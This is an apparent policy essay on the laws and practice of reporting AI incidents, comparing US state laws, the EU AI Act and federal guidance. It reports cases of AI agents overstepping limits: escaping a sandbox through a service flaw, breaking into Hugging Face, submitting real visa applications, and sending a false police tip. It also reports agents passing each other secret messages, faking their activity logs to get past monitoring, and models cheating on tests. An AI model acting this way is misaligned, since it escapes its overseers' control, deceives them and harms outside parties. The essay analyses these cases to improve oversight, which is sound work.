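The best-known ratio is from 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, estimated that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies, along with interviews with workers about close calls. He estimated that there were 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury.

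If Heinrich's ratio held in an industry with one serious accident every three years, a regulator that heard about near misses as well as serious accidents would get roughly two reports a week, instead of one every three years.

Neither ratio is a fixed rule. Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check his figures. Small accidents and disasters also often have different causes. Managers at BP's Texas City refinery took its good record on personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe, but an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005.

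A more recent case from aviation shows how much the number of incidents depends on the definition. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board reviewed flights near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Under a stricter definition, 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, there were 85. Either number would have been a warning, but the Federal Aviation Administration, which had the data, had not acted on the pattern.

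Nobody has a comparable ratio for frontier AI, partly because no law makes companies count.

### The legal definitions

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer, including those too small for its heavier duties, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the term four meanings:

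- someone gets at a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this kills or injures someone;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out.

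New York and Illinois define the term in the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). One strange result of the definition is that if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty under these laws to report the theft until somebody got hurt.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself out of the company.

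| Law | What a developer must report | Does it require actual harm? | Does it cover training, testing and internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | Yes, except for deception by a model | Largely, but not deception in a test designed to elicit it |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same | The same |
| Illinois SB 315, start date disputed | The same | The same | The same |
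| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incidents | Yes, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Disputed, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Serious incidents and serious cybersecurity breaches | Not for a cybersecurity breach | Disputed for models not yet on the market |

Davis Wright Tremaine says the Illinois reporting duty begins on 1 January 2028, while Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the law takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

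The American laws clearly reach beyond products on sale. California requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York does too, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, as does Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The laws are less clear about incidents during training. California's SB 53 covers a company as soon as it starts a large enough training run, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the computing threshold. A model that escaped when its training was 40% complete might therefore not yet count as a frontier model.

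The harm requirement is the bigger limit. Internal use and testing are where a company is most likely to catch a problem before it hurts anyone, and only the clause on deception can apply to problems caught that early.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox. Their only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, then broke into one computer after another on OpenAI's research network until they found one with internet access.

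The models then worked out that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test, and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The public learned of the breach because the victim detected and disclosed it, and because OpenAI then chose to explain it.

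At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception clause could apply. That clause excludes tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED reported when it said the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion, but when they wrote in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

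METR's investigation, published in late August, supplied some of the missing evidence. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. This became public after Snow had told legislators that the hack fell below the threshold.

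The remaining question is whether the breach showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest part of the clause to satisfy, because an intrusion that cost little money and injured nobody falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. There is a reasonable argument that the breach did show such a risk, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. But officials would need to know a lot about the models to settle the question, and the report is supposed to give them that information. Arnold and Llerena make the same objection to the whole clause.

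SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined reportable incidents more broadly. It would have required a report, even if nobody was injured, when a model acted on its own, someone stole its weights or important controls failed, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

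### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

One argument against a duty to report is that the model had not gone on the market. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research and testing before that point. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, adds that the reporting duty in Article 55 is also tied to market access. OpenAI has described the model mainly responsible as an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

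But the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI therefore had duties under the Act to secure it and to report serious incidents. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". That phrase probably refers to tests a company plans to run outside the laboratory, and this incident was not planned that way. But it would be odd if the Act gave a company more protection for accidentally breaking into someone's servers than for running a careful trial with volunteers.

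The other argument is about harm. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious damage to property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

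The case for a duty to report seems stronger under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed and which expressly names cybersecurity breaches. A company that had not signed could rely on the narrower reading of the Act. The Commission is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that the AI Office had found the two companies' initial documents insufficient.

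In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv reported in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report with the EU, and inferred that the company might be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly.

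In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not notified the EU, but The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving a report. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage, so OpenAI would have had a good argument that the law allowed it not to report the incident.

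### Twenty visa applications

An incident involving an Anthropic model was a harder case for the definitions. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the company had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic told the government about the incident and disclosed it publicly in October.

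This incident falls well short of the state definitions. It injured nobody, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model tried to deceive Anthropic. It also caused none of the harms on the EU's list. It isn't clearly a cybersecurity breach either, since the website was open to anyone who wanted to apply for a visa.

A regulator would still want to know about this case. The model had a task limited to a practice environment, hit an ordinary technical fault and carried on in the real world. An agent that did the same with a practice version of a payment system could move real money.

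Federal guidance published in October comes closer to covering it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. That seems right, although a company could argue that 20 incomplete forms are not "significant". The guidance is voluntary, and it leaves out cases in which an attacker directs the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page.

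### Harm with no single moment

Some people may become dependent on a chatbot, or sink deeper into a delusion, over months of conversation, without any single message causing the harm. This kind of harm would be difficult to report in California, because the state's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident and a report has to give the incident's date. A suicide that followed such conversations would probably not qualify either. It would have to count as a "loss of control" of the model, and that term poorly describes a chatbot that is behaving much as its developer trained it to.

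The EU definition is better suited to individual cases because it includes deaths and serious harm to health that an incident causes indirectly, and the Code counts mental health. A company that had good reason to connect its chatbot with a user's suicide might therefore have to report it. But the definition still covers only incidents with an identifiable victim, so it would not include a change that made millions of people slightly worse off.

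Drug regulators have a similar problem with medicines that slightly raise the risk of a common illness. A doctor who sees one heart attack can't tell whether a pill caused it. Regulators therefore collect many individual reports, look for unusual patterns, and make manufacturers send periodic summaries.

AI companies could report rates in the same way. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a model update raised the figure to 0.18%, another 240,000 people a week would have such conversations, but an employee reading individual chats would be unlikely to notice the increase. A law could require a report whenever a rate like this rose by more than a set amount.

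A rise in the rate reported under such a rule would not prove that the chatbot was causing distress, since the distress may have begun elsewhere. The company also writes the software that determines which conversations count, and could lower the rate by changing that software. Even so, a regulator would learn more from a trend measured the same way every month than it does under the present laws.

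### The case for reporting near misses

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. According to the brief, the public learned about the year's incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems were breached, and AI firms' own announcements. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, so those laws evidently had gaps.

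Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies had to report only incidents with mass casualties, the government would learn nothing it wouldn't already know. They would choose reportable events by how much they are likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, and would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They think broad coverage is reasonable because a report under the state laws needs little more than a date, a short description, a note on internal use and an explanation of why the event qualifies.

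The most practical objection is the volume of reports. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and each attempt could count as a near miss under a loose definition. Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. If one in 100,000 contained something that arguably could have led to harm, the company would have had to file around 4,800 reports. NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation handles roughly 100,000 reports a year, but it has specialist staff and decades of experience, and a state emergency office has neither for AI.

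Companies would not have to report every near miss separately. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting them combine reports, and use periodic reports for events that need no urgent response. A company could report an escape from a sandbox individually, but report the number of cheating attempts every quarter, with a few typical examples.

Vagueness is harder to deal with. Almost any event could have caused harm if enough other things had gone wrong. The federal guidance defines a "control near-miss" as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, which leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever fills in the form. Arnold and Llerena's proposal to report "unexpected" behaviour has the same weakness. They would let an agency refine the categories by regulation.

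OpenAI has proposed a more precise rule. In August it asked California to toughen SB 53 and suggested covering conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Because of the word "could", a company would have to report such conduct even if no information was stolen. The rule would cover the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the visa applications, because the model bypassed no security controls. It also would not cover an agent that caused trouble only inside OpenAI.

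A short list of observable events would probably work better than any general test of risk or intention. Examples of such events are a model reaching a network its operator meant to keep it off, submitting something to a live website during a test, or altering a log. Engineers can check whether these things happened without first agreeing whether a model can deceive anyone. The list would miss new kinds of failure, so an agency would have to keep adding to it.

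The most serious objection is that companies may monitor less so that they find fewer incidents to report. California's duty begins when a developer discovers an incident. Illinois has a slightly lower threshold, requiring only enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred, but a company that does not monitor its agents will rarely have those facts. Suppose two companies each have 20 near misses a year, and one monitors well and catches 18 while the other monitors poorly and catches 2. Judging by their reports, the second company would look nine times safer.

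Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, found evidence of this effect in the 1990s when she studied medication errors in eight hospital units. Contrary to her expectation, the better-led teams had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes. Regulators should therefore be slow to treat a high number of reported near misses as a bad sign, and suspicious of a company that reports none.

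This objection also applies to laws that cover only actual harm, though less strongly, because victims tend to notice harm. Near misses often leave no victim to complain. Outside researchers found the German wiki, which none of the monitoring in place had caught. A duty to report near misses therefore needs a minimum standard for monitoring and someone to check that companies meet it. Arnold and Llerena argue similarly that if the duty to report depends on carrying out a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for it, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly.

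### Open models and smaller companies

These duties fall mainly on companies that train very large models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think this leaves out too much. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might never find out, because once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy that the company cannot see.

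The amount of computing used to train a model also doesn't measure how dangerous it is as an agent. The same model is much more dangerous when it controls a company's email and bank account than when it answers questions in a chat window. Matias and Zhang would base the duty to report on how independently a system acts, what tools it can use and where people deploy it. They would also spread the duty along the supply chain, so that reporting does not depend on the original developer seeing everything.

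A frontier company may not know what its own model has done. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. California's law requires a model's developer to report an incident once the developer discovers it. If a testing lab doesn't tell the developer about an incident, the developer may have nothing to report, and the lab has no duty to report it unless it is also a frontier developer.

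Other industries collect reports from many more people. Wei and Heim describe a pesticide reporting network that includes farm workers, doctors, hospitals, poison control centres and several federal agencies, because pesticides can harm people far from the factory. They also cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. Most of those reports come through one central system, and the rest come through at least ten others.

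The argument against wider coverage is that small companies and hobbyists can't afford to monitor their systems the way OpenAI can, and a regulator could hardly find them all. California's legislators said in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though they accepted that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks later. Governor Newsom has been less consistent. He vetoed SB 1047 partly because a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", but a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models above a computing threshold.

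California has some ways to cover more incidents without new legislation. Members of the public can already report critical safety incidents, and the law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Those recommendations could extend the law to more companies, but they would not change the definition of a critical safety incident. A small company whose AI agent broke into a business without injuring anyone would probably still not have to report it.

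A sensible first extension of mandatory reporting would be to businesses that run many agents able to act on other people's systems, whoever trained the model. These businesses can see what their agents do, which the developer of an open model usually cannot, and they are easier to find than individual users. For everyone else, a state could probably manage no more than a simple voluntary form.

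## Getting incidents reported, investigated and acted on

An incident report does little good unless someone notices the incident early, keeps the records, tells the right people, finds the cause and fixes it. AI companies had trouble with several of these steps in 2026.

### Noticing the incident

The developer usually has the best chance of noticing an incident because it holds the logs, but it may not look at them for weeks. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. California's reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so Anthropic might well have met it if the law had applied.

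A regulator can spot slow detection by comparing the date an incident happened with the date it was discovered. Of these two dates, California requires reports to include only the first. Adding the second would take companies almost no extra work.

Slow detection also wastes early warnings. Anthropic's model submitted one of its 20 visa applications in May and the other 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). If someone had caught and investigated the first application, the model might never have submitted the rest.

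Outsiders often notice an incident before the developer does, or at least before the developer discloses it, as happened with the Hugging Face breach and the German wiki. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and told them only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

Independent evaluators have incidents too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted, and it published an account in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that evaluates models, also published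 an incident report that autumn. The American state laws put their reporting duties on frontier developers, so the public depends on evaluators like these to report incidents voluntarily.

Employees may know about an incident that their company would rather not report. California and Illinois protect staff who report to the authorities and require an anonymous internal channel, while New York's RAISE Act does neither, according to *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG. Illinois also requires the company to update the employee who made the report every month and share the disclosures with its directors at least quarterly. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who sees an agent altering a log might not qualify.

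Members of the public can report incidents to California through the secure portal on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Many people would probably report to the company first, but Wei and Heim found that some developers gave users no way to report harm, and that existing forms did not always record what had happened.

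### Keeping the records

Once a company notices an incident, it has to preserve the evidence before someone deletes it. For an AI agent, that means the instructions it received, its actions and written reasoning, the exact version of the model, and the tools and permissions it had. The company should also keep a record of the alerts its staff saw and what they decided to do about them.

Incidents involving AI agents are harder to investigate than ordinary computer failures. Agents may behave differently when given the same task again, so investigators cannot count on reproducing the incident. Agents may also tamper with the evidence, as OpenAI's did when they faked parts of their activity logs. When hundreds of agents are at work, it can be hard to tell which one took which action. In its September 2026 brief, GovAI recommends that the law require more reliable ways of attributing actions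 to agents and specify what data developers must keep.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary federal guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, includes a practice on collecting and retaining evidence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The agencies ask for logs that are hard to tamper with. They also recommend running agents on single-use infrastructure, so that the agents cannot coordinate through it. Single-use infrastructure is good security, but a company that uses it has to copy the logs elsewhere before wiping the machines.

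Poor records can be deliberate. Wei and Heim cite research showing that firms may document less when they fear the records will be used against them in court. Signs of this are a report that gives a confident conclusion without a timeline, or logs with a gap around the time of the incident.

In a memorandum of 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and of the human instructions, warnings and decisions around it. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memorandum singles out "zero data retention", an arrangement in which a model's provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. Customers often want this for good privacy reasons. The memorandum creates no new legal duty and doesn't prescribe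 how to keep records, but a company that can't explain an incident now has more reason to worry about a criminal investigation.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to keeping their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years.

### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

The company then has to notify the authorities. All three state laws have a shorter deadline for emergencies, while the Code sets its deadlines by type of harm.

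| Rules | Deadline for a first report | Recipient | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual summary, from 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An anonymised annual summary, from 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | An anonymised annual summary, from 1 January 2029 |
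| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A law enforcement or public safety agency | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No regular report |

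The Code allows ten days to report a death but only five to report stolen model weights. The deadline for theft is likely shorter because a thief can keep using the weights, so officials have more to gain from acting quickly.

A short deadline works best when the first report can be incomplete. Under the Code, a company files an initial report, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and files a final one within 60 days of resolving it. California lets a company amend its report later. Wei and Heim favour phased reporting for severe incidents because officials learn early that they may need to respond, and the company still has time to investigate.

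An OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised, admitting that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. Companies can avoid sending reports to a general inbox by finding out in advance which officials to contact.

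None of the deadlines in the table covers telling the victim. Data breach laws sometimes cover this, but mostly when personal data is involved, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by rogue agents did not expose any. The federal guidance includes coordination with affected parties among its ten practices and advises companies to set up a channel for victims to contact them.

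Officials keep most of what they receive secret. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and Illinois also exempts reports by employees. KPMG lists no such exemption in New York's act, although the state's general freedom of information law protects trade secrets. The EU's AI Act requires the AI Office to maintain confidentiality. Secrecy is defensible for details that would help an attacker, and companies will probably write more candidly if they don't expect their reports to be published.

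But the annual summaries are unlikely to tell the public much. So few companies are covered, and so few incidents qualify, that an anonymous summary may either make it obvious which company was involved or leave out everything interesting. California's first summary is due within weeks. Fischer and Presta judge that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the state's definition, so the summary could be nearly empty even though the year had many incidents.

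### The federal demand for immediate disclosure

No federal law in the United States clearly requires AI companies to report these incidents, but in October 2026 the White House began asking for reports. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had just set up, said that companies must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. Aydogan, relaying a report by Axios, writes that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

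The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. That began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is responsible for building a system through which companies will warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not accept late reports, poor fixes or "a failure to take responsibility", but they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

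The guidance from NIST and its partner agencies followed on 16 October. It has ten practices in five stages:

- prepare, by designing technical controls and training staff to respond;
- detect, by monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work;
- respond, by collecting evidence and shutting down the activity;
- recover, by strengthening containment before letting the agents run again;
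- report, by coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public.

The advice includes limiting agents to an approved list of network addresses where possible, scoring the severity of incidents, running drills, and assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in a company's security. NIST, NSA and CISA also want companies to build, in advance, ways to stop an agent quickly. A company that had followed this advice in the spring might have avoided some of the year's incidents.

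The federal approach therefore combines a demand that sounds mandatory with guidance that is explicitly voluntary. It doesn't define "immediate" in hours, and a company can't know what will happen if it reports late. This may still work for a while because there are only a few frontier developers and none wants a fight with the White House, but it would be a weak basis for dealing with a company that did want one.

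The federal guidance also doesn't replace the state laws. KPMG notes that all three laws let a company follow federal incident reporting requirements instead, but only if these are at least as strict. Voluntary guidance without a deadline would probably not qualify. For now, a company with a serious incident may have to report to three states, the EU and the federal government, each on its own timetable. Cybersecurity reporting shows the problems this can cause. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of which duplicate each other, and say that this makes the data hard to combine.

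### Triage and investigation

Officials who receive reports must decide which ones need attention first. They should send a few kinds of event, such as stolen weights, loss of control and help with a biological weapon, straight to investigators whether or not anyone was hurt. Sorting reports by harm alone would be a mistake, because a model that escapes and does nothing may be more worrying than one that deletes a customer's files. Officials can count the other reports and look for patterns, since the same small failure at three companies suggests a common cause.

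Triage can fail because nobody on duty understands the report, or because each company describes its incidents in its own words. The signs are unanswered reports and repeated incidents that nobody connects. Wei and Heim mention that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports because a long list of incidents makes them look bad.

After an incident is reported, the company usually investigates the cause itself. It knows its systems best and can start at once, but it also decides which questions to ask and may stop at the first convenient answer. In the visa case, that answer is that a practice form failed to load. Fixing the form would prevent that exact incident, but an investigator should also ask why a model in a test could reach a live government website and why nothing stopped it from submitting there.

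To its credit, OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach. GovAI judges that voluntary investigations like this one produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Neither the EU nor the states require an independent investigation. GovAI would make one compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a permanent agency to investigate AI incidents. The agency would be modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The board identifies a probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot regulate or fine anyone. Manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations, partly to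 get access to the information, and litigants may not use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

A body that investigates AI incidents would need the right to examine models and logs and interview staff. Otherwise it would have to rely on the company's own account. It would also need people who can understand the evidence, and auditors and AI companies are already competing for them. Since serious incidents are fairly rare, a small permanent team that could bring in outside experts might be enough.

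### Fixing the fault and sharing the lesson

The state laws require a report but no plan for fixing the fault. Reports under the EU Code should cover somewhat more, including a root-cause analysis and an account of the company's response. GovAI wants regulators to require a plan, check that the company has carried it out, and make sure other developers learn from it.

Checking fixes matters because an obvious one may not work. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July incident, it told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, so a company that closed the case after adding such a warning to its instructions would not have fixed the problem. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often included the claim that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much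 of the improvement would carry over to real use.

Sharing lessons between companies depends mostly on goodwill. Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, describes an agreement among leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and worrying new capabilities. It found that the details of how they use the agreement are unclear. The companies are competitors, and one that describes a failure may reveal how it trains or runs its models.

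Disclosing incidents can also create a real security problem. Wei and Heim point out that publicising a vulnerability can help attackers, whereas people need to know about a safety hazard to avoid it. Many AI incidents involve both. Other companies needed to know quickly about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used to escape, but the public could wait for the technical details until someone had fixed it.

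### Reporting to learn and reporting to assign blame

Other industries have had decades to work out who should receive incident reports. Wei and Heim studied nine of them in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Few reporting systems achieve both learning and accountability, partly because people admit less to someone who can punish them.

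Aviation encourages reporting by keeping the collection of reports separate from regulation. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and hazards in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA and not by the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's staff remove names and identifying details, look for patterns and send out warnings. With some exceptions, the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, it will normally waive the penalty as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it to NASA within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and some contained information that was available nowhere else.

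The Federal Railroad Administration copied this design, and NASA runs the railway system too. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. So having a trusted organization receive the reports is not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part.

AI may turn out to be more like rail than aviation. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information, and that their staff mostly lack the unions that help run some of aviation's reporting programmes. Harm from a general-purpose model can also appear in any industry, so many of the people who know about it will not work for an AI company. But aviation's system relies more on individuals than on companies, so a confidential channel for engineers at AI companies, run by a body with no power over their employers, could start even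 if some companies were unenthusiastic. Those engineers would still need protection from their employers' confidentiality agreements.

Mandatory reporting to a regulator also lets officials warn the public, order a remedy or bring a case, and the prospect of having to report may itself make companies more careful. Aniket Kesari, whose research Wei and Heim cite, found that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Mandates also bring in reports that regulators would not otherwise receive. By one estimate, manufacturers that are legally required to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the Food and Drug Administration's database of problems with medical products.

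But companies look for gaps in such duties. Some state laws excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this gap. Carmakers exploited vague rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. They denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problem the regulator had found.

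CSET found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could properly compare. Dixon and Frase therefore propose combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and a simple channel for the public, all using a shared set of categories. They also suggest collecting some technical data automatically, so that less depends on what people remember or choose to write down.

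A hybrid system seems right for AI. A regulator should receive reports of a short list of serious events that companies must disclose, and a separate body without the power to punish should receive near misses and confidential reports from staff. California has part of this system, since its emergency office takes both mandatory reports and reports from the public. But state law lets that office pass reports to other agencies, so an engineer has little reason to feel safe reporting an embarrassing near miss there.

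### Should early reporting bring protection?

A safe harbour rule protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports an incident promptly and honestly. The case for one is that a candid report can be used against the company that writes it. Hoefer observes that a report explaining what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew is also very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which the other side in a lawsuit obtains documents.

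People disagree about how much incident reporting increases a company's legal risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warns that reporting could open companies up to litigation. In the same article, a representative of the nonprofit The Future Society argues that a well-designed system reduces the risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. The nonprofit's recent report on AI incidents (The Future Society, 2026) lists late detection and poor documentation among the main problems. Both views of the legal risk can be right, because a prompt report helps a company that was careful and hurts one that wasn't.

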